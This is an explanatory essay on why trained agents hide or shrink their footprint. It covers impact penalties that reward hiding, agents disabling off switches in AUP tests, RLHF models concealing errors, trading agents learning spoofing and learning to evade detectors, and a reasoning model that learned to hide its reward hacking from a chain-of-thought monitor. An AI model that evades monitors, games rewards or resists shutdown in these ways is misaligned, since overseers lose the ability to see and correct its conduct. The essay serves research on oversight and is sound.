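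Suppose an agent earns 10 points for freeing up space on a shared disk and loses 0.1 points for each logged deletion of someone else's file. It can delete 40 such files openly. It can delete the same 40 with the log switched off for most of the job, which leaves only 5 deletions on record but takes extra work that lowers its score by 1 point. Or it can check who owns each file, which lowers its score by 2 points, and wrongly delete only 5.

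| Plan | Other people's files deleted | Deletions in the log | Reward if the penalty uses the log | Reward if the penalty uses the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 40 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Hidden | 40 | 5 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 |

The open and hidden plans do identical damage, but when the penalty is based on the log, the hidden plan earns 2.5 points more than the open plan and one point more than the careful plan. Raising λ doesn't reduce the lead over the careful plan, because the hidden and careful plans leave the same record and receive the same penalty at every weight. With no penalty, the agent would have done best by deleting the files openly, so the penalty made hiding worthwhile.

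A penalty on recorded impact penalises an agent for being detected, whatever its designer intended. If administrators rely on the log, an agent that chooses a hidden plan because it leaves a smaller record is evading oversight.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) compute an AUP-style penalty from overseers' scores. They show that the penalty needs a much larger weight when the overseers score a harmful action almost the same as the safe default. If the two scores are identical, the penalty is zero, so no weight is large enough.

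Training can reward hiding even without a penalty on impact. Many developers train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which the reward comes from people's comparisons of a model's attempts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those people see only part of what the model did. In the paper's example, an assistant installing software can send its error messages where the user won't see them. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points and a failed one 0, and a user who sees no error assumes a 70% chance of success. A failed installation then scores 0 if the error is visible and 7 if it is hidden.

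Lang and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that if the policy such training favours is worse than the best one available, it either makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would, spends effort on looking good, or does both. Training on appearances can therefore increase an agent's footprint as well as reduce it. An agent trying to look good may, for instance, fill the screen with verbose logs it doesn't need.

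### When being noticed is itself an impact

Measuring the disk would remove the reason to hide in the table, but accurate measurement doesn't always remove the reason to hide, because what people know is part of the state of the world. In Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, an AI has to paint all cars pink with as little other effect as possible. Owners who see their cars will gasp and ask what happened, which they wouldn't do if the AI had done nothing. Whoever asked for pink cars presumably wanted people to see them, but even a perfectly accurate measure of impact counts these reactions as impact, so the AI can score better by obscuring people's vision.

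One of Armstrong and Levinstein's definitions goes as far as equating low impact with undetectability. If nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably changed very little. Their detector is an ideal reasoner with access to evidence from, say, fifty years later, so switching off a log wouldn't fool it. An effect that even this reasoner can't find has more or less vanished. (As printed, one version of their measure increases as the AI becomes harder to detect, so it would need inverting to serve as a penalty.)

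However, the ideal reasoner would notice the pink cars. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that news that an AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI. In that case, no value of μ, their name for the penalty's weight, allows the AI to be both useful and low in impact. They suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box "to prevent us from seeing that the AI is active", so that its mere existence has no visible effect. They also consider putting a person or a chatbot in the box, so that a message from it no longer proves that the AI is on. The penalty then gives the AI a reason to imitate its companion perfectly.

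AUP seems less exposed to this problem because it counts only changes in what the agent itself can achieve. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that proposed AUP, treats painting cars pink as low impact because the agent can still do almost anything else afterwards. But the overseer's reaction still affects the penalty, because an agent can achieve nothing once its overseer has switched it off.

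Turner and colleagues consider an agent whose operators will shut it down unless it acts. The agent could keep all its goals within reach by hiding in the factory. A penalty on lost abilities alone would not discourage this, so AUP also penalises gains. In their tests, the variants that penalised only losses disabled the off switch, as did a version that penalised gains but looked only one step ahead. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next. With their usual settings, a goal of staying on is therefore worth 250 units after disabling the switch and 249 after waiting, a negligible difference. A version that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone.

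AUP's formula also rewards actions that nobody notices but discourages covering them up afterwards, a consequence that Turner and colleagues don't test. Suppose an overseer will shut the agent down after noticing a certain action, but will leave it running if it does nothing. Shutdown reduces the agent's ability to achieve every extra goal to zero, so the noticed action incurs the full penalty of λ = 0.67 and a one-point task earns only 0.33. If nobody notices the same action, it earns close to a full point. Once the agent has acted and doing nothing would lead to shutdown, a cover-up that prevents shutdown counts as a large gain in ability and is penalized.

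### Removing the reward for hiding

The natural first step is still to measure the state rather than the record, and in the disk example this makes the careful plan the best. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI compute the penalty from its own estimates, so an AI that knows it deleted 40 files is penalised for all 40, regardless of what is in the log. Naiff and Goel point out that such schemes assume the agent doesn't tamper with its own model of the world. The schemes also need an agent whose calculations the designer can specify. A language model's score usually comes from an outside program or person, who may have little information besides records.

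For the pink cars, the designer could exempt the intended result and everything that follows from it. Arbital objects that this allows too much. If the paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread follows from painting the cars just as the owners' surprise does. We could exempt the surprise and not the spread because only the spread is bad, but penalising impact was attractive because it didn't require a list of bad things. The article also considers exempting only what most ways of doing the task would cause, which would cover the attention that pink cars attract but not the spread of replicating paint. But this would also exempt a typical release of radioactivity when an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, and we would want it to release as little as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt only the content of the AI's message, which removes the reason to suppress it, though they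 stress that this does nothing to make the message safe.

Designers can also use an impact measure to decide what the agent must report. Arbital suggests using it to alert operators to all of a plan's large effects, in order of size. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high value as a sign that the designer should give feedback. If reporting an effect doesn't lower the agent's expected score, the agent gains nothing by hiding it. But if a plan is worth 10 points and operators reject 30% of the plans they hear about, reporting lowers the expected score by 3 points, which again gives the agent a reason to hide effects. The reports would have to rest on evidence that the agent can't alter.

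*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) proposes treating changes in people's beliefs as side effects in their own right. This includes cases where a covert change to the world leaves people believing things that are no longer true. A designer could penalise false beliefs directly, and hiding the deletions would then add to the penalty. The penalty should be on false beliefs rather than changed ones, because an agent told to keep people's beliefs stable while it changes the world has a reason to hide the change.

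Klassen and colleagues' experiments use a looser rule, which adds the reward a person can expect afterwards to the robot's own. In a simulated kitchen, the robot walks around a wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over, which lowers its own reward by 2 points but spares the person a loss of 10. In another test, it closes a cupboard so that the person won't find some expired food and eat it. This keeps the person from learning something true, for their own good. The rule counts a belief only through its effect on the person's reward, so it doesn't penalise a harmless deception.

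### What conduct reveals about a reward

Someone who meets a quiet agent has to infer the reward it maximises from its conduct. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed that a reward of zero for everything fits any conduct, since no other conduct would have earned more.

Less trivial rewards have the same problem. Turner and colleagues note that the best policy stays the same if we multiply every reward by the same positive number or add the same constant to each. A crawler that earns 1 point a page and loses 2 for each complaint therefore behaves like one that earns 10 and loses 20. Rewards that differ only in situations that never arise also fit the same behaviour.

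We can learn more from an agent that doesn't always choose the best option. A common model assumes that it chooses between two courses of events with probability

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*G*₁ − *G*₂))),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are their total rewards and β measures how reliably it picks the better one. With β = 1, an agent that picks the first course 73% of the time values it one point more than the second. Lang and colleagues restate a theorem of Skalse and colleagues: the choice probabilities for all possible pairs determine every total, up to one constant added to them all. The rewards for individual steps may still be ambiguous.

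This result would be very useful for catching an agent that dislikes being seen. We could repeatedly offer it the same job at the same price, with and without a log, and calculate from its choices how much the log matters to it. But we would need to know its choice rule, including β, and the agent would need to know which version of the job had the log. Lang and colleagues find that when the chooser sees only part of what happens, even an analyst who knows exactly what it believes cannot always work out all the totals from its choices.

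If we don't know how the agent chooses, its behaviour is compatible with many more motives. An agent that always takes the best action according to a reward *R* behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action according to −*R*. A job that runs unnoticed every night might belong to an agent that skilfully avoids attention, or to one that wants attention and consistently fails to get it. The second explanation is implausible, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to rule it out either. Lang and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the conclusion that we can't learn both people's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions.

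Ordinary mistakes cause the same ambiguity. An agent that wrongly believes processor time is expensive acts like one that knows it is free but avoids using it for some other reason.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two agents run jobs on a cluster, and each earns 20√*h* points for *h* hours of processor time, so that extra hours help less and less. As before, a fee of *c* = 2 points an hour costs the thrifty agent as much on average as a detection penalty with *D* = 200 points and *k* = 1% an hour costs the fearful one, so both maximise

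20√*h* − 2*h*,

which is largest at *h* = 25. The hours they choose under other conditions follow from the same calculation.

| Change | Thrifty agent | Fearful agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Price and chance of notice both halve | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Only the price halves | 100 hours | 25 hours |
| Only the chance of notice halves | 25 hours | 100 hours |

On a real cluster, the bill and the administrator's list of heavy users may well be based on the same measure of usage. Price and visibility then rise and fall together, so an investigator could watch the two agents for years without seeing them behave differently.

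An agent may also have both motives. Let α be the weight that it puts on the price. It then does best when

√*h* = 10 / (α*c* + *Dk*).

The investigator can work out the sum α*c* + *Dk* from the hours alone, but not α*c* and *Dk* separately. If the price is always 200 times the chance of notice, the sum equals *k*(200α + *D*), and every further observation gives the same value of 200α + *D*. That value is 200 for the thrifty agent (α = 1, *D* = 0), the fearful agent (α = 0, *D* = 200) and an agent halfway between them (α = ½, *D* = 100). Once the price and the chance of notice vary separately, two observations are enough to find both α and *D*. The halfway agent, for example, goes from 25 hours to about 44 when either one halves and the other stays fixed.

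Without knowing the figure of 20 in the formula, the investigator can find only the ratio of *D* to α, but that is enough to tell an agent that is saving resources from one that is avoiding detection. An agent that also limits its use of resources for other users' sake has a third weight, and finding it requires a third condition that varies separately, such as how busy the cluster is.

As with the traders, the agent has to know about a change and respond to it. The agent may also interpret a change differently from how the investigator intended. If it believes that an unlogged queue is free, it will think that removing the log lowers the price, and it will expand its footprint even if thrift is its only motive.

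The theorems about inferring rewards prove only that behaviour alone can't identify a motive if we allow every possible reward and every possible way of choosing. Some motives can still be more likely than others, and some behaviour has few plausible explanations. For example, secrecy is almost the only plausible reason for an insider to add noise before disclosure. If we assume that the agent plans competently, we can also rule out the possibility that it wants attention but always fails to get it. An intervention that varies price and visibility separately can distinguish an agent that wants to spend less from one that fears being noticed.

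If a program explicitly calculates a penalty, anyone with the code can also check whether the penalty uses the disk or the log. A language model's developer can likewise check the reward used in training, but many different habits would have scored equally well on the training tasks, so the reward doesn't show which one the model learned.

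## Simulated markets: what trading agents learn from profit alone

In a simulated market, researchers can choose an agent's reward, let the agent learn from it, and then read every order it places. Several have tested whether an agent rewarded only for profit will learn *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Spoofing enlarges a trader's footprint, because it works only if others see the orders. US law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel. That definition is hard to apply to a program, so researchers running simulations usually use the word for a pattern of orders.

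### A market that rewards spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) used a simulated market with 1,010 background traders. Five hundred place orders at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 trade whenever the price departs from their own estimate. The other ten are fast traders that predict the next price move from the order book (the list of unfilled orders), so a spoofer can fool them.

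Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer. It buys shares, places more buy orders just below the best price on offer, and waits for others to bid the price up in response to the apparent demand. It then sells its shares and cancels the orders. Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days with various settings, including 200 days with the deceptive part turned off. Spoofing was profitable, at the expense of the order-book traders. The other thousand traders did slightly better than usual, presumably because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them.

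Byrd also used these simulations to train a neural network to recognise the spoofer's activity. Each trader's actions were split into sequences of 20, which gave 2,611,707 sequences, about 3.2% of them from the spoofer. In the final version, the network's only inputs are whether each action places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or sell. On a held-out fifth of the data, it wrongly flagged 36 sequences and missed one of the spoofer's.

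The task was easier than that accuracy suggests. Every example of spoofing came from the same program, and Byrd shuffled the sequences before splitting them into training and test sets, so the network could train on one part of a trader's day and be tested on another.

### Profit with no rule against spoofing

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with an agent that learns by *Q-learning*. It keeps a table of estimated earnings for each action in each situation, and updates the table as it trades. Each situation is defined by up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent holds shares or has unfilled orders, so there are at most 128 situations. The agent has six actions: buy immediately, post a buy order slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its orders, refresh them, or do nothing. Its reward is the dollar gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every request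 it sends to the exchange.

After ten days of training, a restricted agent that could only buy, sell or wait earned a few hundred dollars a day. The full agent earned between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its posted orders. The detector's reading averaged 0.755 on a scale from 0 (innocent) to 1 (spoofing).

| Trader | Average detector reading | Trader's daily profit | Average daily loss of an order-book trader |
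|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | $158,853 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Same, with the detector adjusting its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |
| Same, with the detector adjusting its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |

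The last column leaves out the fastest order-book trader, whose results were better. For the learner with all six actions, the dollar figures are for its largest posted orders, while the reading is an average over all sizes.

In the fourth row, the detector measured the agent without affecting it. The agent learned to deceive because deception was profitable, even though nobody rewarded deception itself and there was no overseer to avoid. Evidence that an agent misleads its counterparties is therefore weak evidence that it also evades its overseers.

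"Learning to spoof" may overstate what the agent discovered. Byrd had already used the hand-written policy to check that these situations and actions were enough for spoofing. The agent had to find a profitable sequence for a handful of actions, in a market where ten traders reliably reacted to them.

### Training against the detector

Byrd used the detector in training in two ways. One was to shrink the reward for a profitable trade according to the reading Θ on the agent's last 20 actions:

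adjusted reward = reward × (1 − Θ).

A $1,000 profit counts as $950 if the detector's reading is 0.05 and as $100 if it is 0.9. Because the penalty depends on detection, the agent can reduce it by giving up spoofing or by trading in a way the detector doesn't recognise.

The other method adjusts the agent's choices. Before each action, the detector reads the sequence that the action would complete, and the agent picks action *a* with a probability proportional to

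exp(*Q*(*a*) × [1 − Θ(*a*)]),

where *Q*(*a*) is what the agent expects to earn from it. Suppose one action has a value of 3 and another has a value of 1. Without the detector, the agent picks the first 88% of the time. If the detector gives the first a reading of 0.9 and the second a reading of 0, that falls to 33%. (Because the formula multiplies, it also makes a flagged action more likely if the agent expects to lose money on it.)

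Both methods cut the reading by at least 90% and left the agent with about a third of its profit. Byrd concludes that the agents learned to earn high profits without spoofing, but acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

The low readings alone can't show whether the agents learned not to spoof or learned to spoof in ways the detector misses, because Byrd used the same detector to guide the training and evaluate the result. The order-book traders' losses, a more independent measure, fell by almost 90% but were still nearly 50 times as high as with the learner that could not spoof. The guided agents also earned about 40 times as much as the honest policy, and Byrd doesn't identify an honest strategy that would earn so much.

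Blind spots are only one possible explanation. The guided agents could post buy orders that they were willing to have filled, and the order-book traders might have lost money by reacting to those too. Some of the losses may also come from spoofing that the detector still caught. If losses rise in proportion to the reading, scaling from the unguided learner's figures gives losses of about $43,000 and $72,000 for the two guided agents, which would explain half or more of the actual losses. Scaling from the hand-written spoofer's figures gives only about $8,000 and $14,000. An elaborate disguise is less likely because the agents were simple and saw neither the detector's reading nor their own last 20 actions.

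Byrd does not report three tests that would help settle the matter. One is to check the agents with a second detector, built from different examples and kept out of training. Another is to count how often the agents cancelled their posted orders just after selling. The third is to switch off the original detector after training. An agent whose choices the detector adjusted may still have a table in which spoofing has the highest value, so it might start spoofing again at once, whereas one that learned from adjusted rewards would probably keep behaving as it did in training.

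In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) explicitly trained a manipulator to evade a detector, which was learning to tell the manipulator's orders from those of a market maker, who posts orders both to buy and to sell. In their examples, the manipulator's orders came to resemble legitimate market making rather than its original strategy. A separate simulation measured how well the disguised orders still manipulated the market. Their manipulator started with a manipulative strategy and learned to disguise it, whereas Byrd's agent started without one and learned to earn money under a detection penalty. Their result shows that training against a detector can teach disguise, but not that Byrd's milder method did so.

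Fines on the conduct itself avoid this problem, if someone can apply them. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) calculated the best strategy for a trader in a small model with eight situations. When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most situations. From one situation, spoofing reached the trader's target in two steps instead of four. Raising the cost of every manipulative action from 1 point to 4.53 made honest trading the only best choice. Lowering spoofing's success rate to one in two, or to one in ten, did not have this effect.

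Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave the trader a list of manipulative actions, so their model can't show whether an agent would discover them. The model also fines every such action, so the trader has no reason to disguise one. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) also find that their model investor spoofs less as the fine increases. A real regulator has to detect spoofing before fining anyone, so its position is closer to Byrd's.

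### Manipulation from ordinary actions

Later researchers have asked whether manipulation is profitable in more realistic conditions. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) modelled a market maker whose algorithm can place only ordinary orders, though a certain sequence of them amounts to spoofing. They based the market's reactions on Nasdaq data for six stocks. In that data, orders to buy Apple shares immediately arrived almost nine times as often when buy orders dominated the book as when sell orders did.

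For all six stocks, the most profitable strategy included spoofing if the market maker was willing enough to hold unsold shares for a while. The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy, but we can't infer from it how often real algorithms do. It also depends on the assumption that traders respond to spoofing as they responded to the imbalances in the data, many of which presumably came from genuine orders.

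In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a doctoral thesis that develops this model, García Arenas (2025) uses "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker would rather the misleading order went unfilled. In other cases, the market maker welcomes a fill because it expects to reverse the trade quickly at a profit. The same large order can belong to either kind, so the order record alone may not show which it is. However, if an algorithm stores an expected value for each situation, an investigator could check whether the value for being filled is higher than the value for not being filled.

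A trader can manipulate a market even with small, evenly spaced orders. In Almgren and Chriss's simplest model, splitting an order doesn't change its permanent effect on the price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, used a market where an order's permanent effect grows only with the 0.1th power of its size, so splitting one order into ten equal parts moves the price about eight times as far. A trader can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at the end. This trader splits orders to increase their effect on the price, which is the opposite of the pension fund's reason.

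For 500 rounds, Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a deep reinforcement-learning agent, which uses neural networks instead of a table. It learned to buy steadily for 20 steps and sell on the last. In tests, this strategy made a small but statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of price volatility but not at the highest, which they estimated from Microsoft's share price.

How much the agent discovered is debatable. As printed, the reward formula rewards the agent for buying, and the rules force it to sell everything on the last step, so the formula explains the direction of its trades. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first. But the agent did learn to keep its purchases small enough for the scheme to be profitable.

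A manipulator may also lose money in the market that an investigator is watching. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated traders who could profit from moving a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices. Deep reinforcement learning produced some of the manipulative strategies. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained from the benchmark. Someone who saw only its market trades might take it for an incompetent trader.

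### Language models as traders

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models in Kyle's market, with two informed traders instead of one. If both order less, the price moves less and both earn more, as in a cartel. With the market's depth set to 2, competing traders would each order about 1.41 units for each unit of private value, and cartel members would each order about 1.06. In one experiment, two copies of a trained model each ordered 1 unit and earned about 15% more than competitors would.

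Tran and Yu tested whether either copy would punish the other for trading more by cloning the running market and forcing one trader to place a more aggressive order in the clone. They kept all the random draws the same, so only that order could change the other trader's behavior. The other trader didn't respond, and it also ordered the same amount when trading alone. The model had learned to order exactly the value in its prompt, so its small orders were a habit, even though they looked like a strategy.

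In a pricing game, Tran and Yu found pairs of trained models that charged the same high price and earned almost the same profits, but responded differently to a forced 10% price cut. Models trained against a rival that copied their prices didn't react, while models trained against a rival that undercut them matched the cut in full. Matching the cut was enough to sustain the high price in only four of nine training runs.

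*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated trading by language models that learned nothing from profit during the experiment. Models given legitimate trading tasks set off no spoofing-type alerts, though the researchers stress that an absence of alerts doesn't prove compliance.

### From simulated markets to real ones

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, concludes from earlier simulations that spoofing by agents "arises often". Simulations like Byrd's can't establish how often it would arise in practice, because the researcher first makes sure that spoofing is profitable. With Byrd's unguided learner, nine order-book traders lose an average of $757,000 each per day and keep trading by the same rules. Real firms would change their programs or stop trading.

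The simulated enforcement is also unrealistic. Byrd's detector affects an agent's reward or choices immediately, whereas a real regulator's penalties may arrive years later. An agent that learns from each day's profit might never receive such a penalty in training. Real regulators can also change their methods, unlike a fixed detector.

We also can't assume that a general-purpose language model would learn what a Q-learning agent does. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of markets, while a language model has probably been trained on text about spoofing and the law against it. That training might lead it to refuse to spoof, or to find the strategy sooner.

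Tran and Yu's results suggest that such starting tendencies matter a great deal. The best response to the undercutting rival in their simulation was a costly price war. In each of nine training runs, the language model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and never learned to use the strategy. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, though they had about 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars during the language model's training, it learned to wage them in all four runs, but in three of those runs it did so mostly in situations like those where they had forced one.

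## Training experiments on language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human text. Its developer then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen some of the resulting habits and weaken others. Either stage can leave a model with a small footprint. Five training pressures that could do this differ in what they predict when nobody is supervising. (A *token* is the unit in which models read and write text, usually a word or part of one.)

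| Training pressure | Small footprint it should produce | Should it depend on an overseer's presence? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price on tokens, tool calls or computing time | Shorter reasoning, fewer calls | No | Experiments for the saving, reasoning for the overseer |
| A penalty on side effects | Fewer lasting changes | No if the penalty measures the world, possibly if it measures a record | Experiments in small grid worlds, reasoning for language models |
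| Reward for finishing tasks when websites block agents that identify themselves | Requests that look like an ordinary visitor's | No, it depends on what the website blocks | Reasoning |
| A detection penalty | Less of whatever the monitor recognises | Only if the model could tell during training when the monitor was on | Experiments for the loss of detection, reasoning for the overseer |
| Imitation of human text about privacy and about covering up | Discretion or concealment, depending on which kind of text the situation resembles | Possibly, if the situation contains signs that someone is watching | Reasoning |

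To illustrate the row on blocked requests, suppose an agent has to collect prices from ten online shops and earns a point for each. Six of the shops refuse any request identified as coming from an AI agent. An agent that always identifies itself earns 4 points, and one that poses as an ordinary browser earns 10, so reinforcement learning would favour the second. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether the developer is watching, the trained agent would probably not identify itself as an AI agent even while its developer reads every log entry. It would be concealing its identity from the shops, not evading oversight. The developer could remove this incentive by giving a full point for each reported refusal, since both agents would then earn 10.

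The effects of imitating human text are harder to reason about. That text includes advice to collect no more personal data than necessary, as well as novels and court reports in which people shred documents before auditors arrive. A model trained on both could act differently when a prompt mentions an auditor, even if no reward ever favoured hiding. An overseer who saw the difference might wrongly conclude that the developer had trained the model with a detection penalty. Imitation may also supply the strategies that later training rewards. Tran and Yu had to force their language models into price wars before reinforcement learning could teach the strategy. But covering up appears often in human writing, so a model is likely to try it occasionally without being forced.

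### When a monitor's verdict enters the reward

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known experiment on a detection penalty for language models. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it was supposed to write software that passed a set of tests. The model found ways to cheat, such as making the program exit before the tests had run. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating. GPT-4o caught 95% of the most widespread kinds of cheating when it could read the model's reasoning text, but only 60% when it could see just the model's actions. The reasoning text helped because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat.

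Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. The model cheated less after a little of this training. After more training, it still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped writing about it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

As with the penalty based on a log of deleted files, the model could raise its score either by behaving better or by keeping its misbehaviour out of the record. After training, the model's code showed the same kind of conduct as before, but the text explaining it had changed. Showing this requires a measure of cheating that doesn't rely on the monitor's reading of the reasoning text, just as Byrd's trading experiment required a second detector.

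The result shows that a detection penalty can train a model not to disclose what it does. The model might not start disclosing again if the monitor were switched off, because silence learned under constant monitoring may have become a habit.

Developers have also applied this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that in some training runs for recent models, the language models that scored each attempt could see the attempt's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's evidence that this did little harm. (CoT is chain of thought, and RL is reinforcement learning.) For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models, OpenAI used the affected scoring model in 1.5% of the attempts.

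OpenAI's main arguments were that seeing the reasoning text had no easily measured effect on the scores, and that a measure introduced by Guan, Wang and colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. This measure tests how well a monitor can work out facts about a model's behaviour. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

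Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too narrow for either argument to rule out. For example, if the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the scoring model marked down only those, about 15 attempts in every million would be marked down. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Over a very large training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning such wishes while its reasoning stayed just as informative about everything else. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed this or other worrying content at perhaps 3%.

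OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately scored reasoning text, and found that various amounts of this training did not change the properties it examined. In all but one of these experiments, the scoring affected more attempts than in any of the released models. The reviewer finds this convincing for the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that a rare admission might disappear sooner than a general style. A model that had lost only such admissions might still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, but its overseers would no longer have an early warning.

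Anthropic made a similar mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. During Claude Mythos's training, a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time.

These accidents make it harder to follow the advice to look at a model's training when its behaviour doesn't reveal its motive. A developer can read the reward code and sincerely report that it contains no penalty for candid reasoning, even though a scoring model elsewhere in the system has been receiving the reasoning as input. OpenAI found its errors only after building a tool to search for them.

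### A price on words and tool calls

Developers also have an ordinary reason to want less reasoning text, which is that every token costs money. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained models on maths problems with a reward of zero for a wrong answer and, for a correct one,

1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90. The reward is 0.85 for a correct answer one standard deviation longer and 0.95 for one that much shorter. Since α is below 1, a long correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

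They tested the trained models on school math problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and problems from a national competition (AIME 2024). These are the results for the larger of their two models, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K: tokens, accuracy | MATH500: tokens, accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,626, 92.6% | 4,044, 93.3% | 13,173, 55.7% |
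| α = 0 | 1,346, 93.6% | 3,340, 92.7% | 11,725, 53.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 813, 91.7% | 2,824, 92.1% | 10,893, 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249, 88.9% | 1,978, 88.3% | 9,209, 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106, 82.3% | 1,719, 83.3% | 9,832, 51.3% |

Part of the reduction in text came from training without any penalty, so α = 0 is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, a penalty of α = 0.2 cut the text by 82% on school problems and by 21% on competition problems. An agent trying to use few resources should cut more on easy problems, where long reasoning helps less. When asked what 1 + 1 is, the original model wrote more than a page, including discussions of Boolean algebra and Roman numerals. After training at α = 0.4, it reasoned for three sentences.

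Tool calls respond to a price as well. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, trained small language models that could search for information or run Python code. Ordinary training had taught such models to call a tool even for elementary arithmetic. For each question, the new method collects 16 attempts, at least two of them with tools disabled, and multiplies the reward for each attempt by

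*d* + (1 − *d*) × exp(−β(*c* − *c*ₘᵢₙ)).

Here *d* is the fraction of attempts that were wrong, *c* is the number of calls in this attempt, *c*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a correct attempt that makes two more calls than *c*ₘᵢₙ keeps 45% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts were right. It keeps 92% if only two were right, because the question is evidently hard and the extra calls may have helped.

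Compared with a standard training method, the models made 18% to 25% fewer calls, and their average performance rose by 7% to 10%. The penalty on calls may not fully explain the better answers, since Chen and colleagues also changed how much the models learned from uncertain and overconfident steps. The reduction in calls varied by type of question. On maths problems, one model made 0.99 calls per question, slightly more than the 0.96 with the standard method, but on questions that required looking things up, its calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08.

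The operator of the search service would see over a quarter fewer requests per question from that model. The reward explains the drop, since it depends only on the answer, its format and the number of calls, not on whether anyone is watching. We would therefore expect the model to make just as few calls when nobody is keeping a log, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### What shorter reasoning tells an overseer

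Reasoning text costs money to generate, but it also helps overseers supervise the model. If a model writes less of it, an overseer has to work out whether the text is short because tokens are expensive or because training penalised what it revealed. An investigator faces much the same question on finding a trader's small orders or a crawler's occasional requests.

The length penalty should shorten the text fairly generally, while the detection penalty should remove the specific sentences that a monitor penalizes. Suppose correct answers to a problem have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, and α = 0.2. Near the average length, cutting a 20-token sentence raises Arora and Zanette's reward by about 0.001, so the sentence is worth keeping if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. An admission of cheating and a remark about Roman numerals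 are equally dispensable under this penalty if neither helps with the problem. A monitor that deducted half a point for the admission would put 500 times as much pressure on that sentence and none on the remark about Roman numerals.

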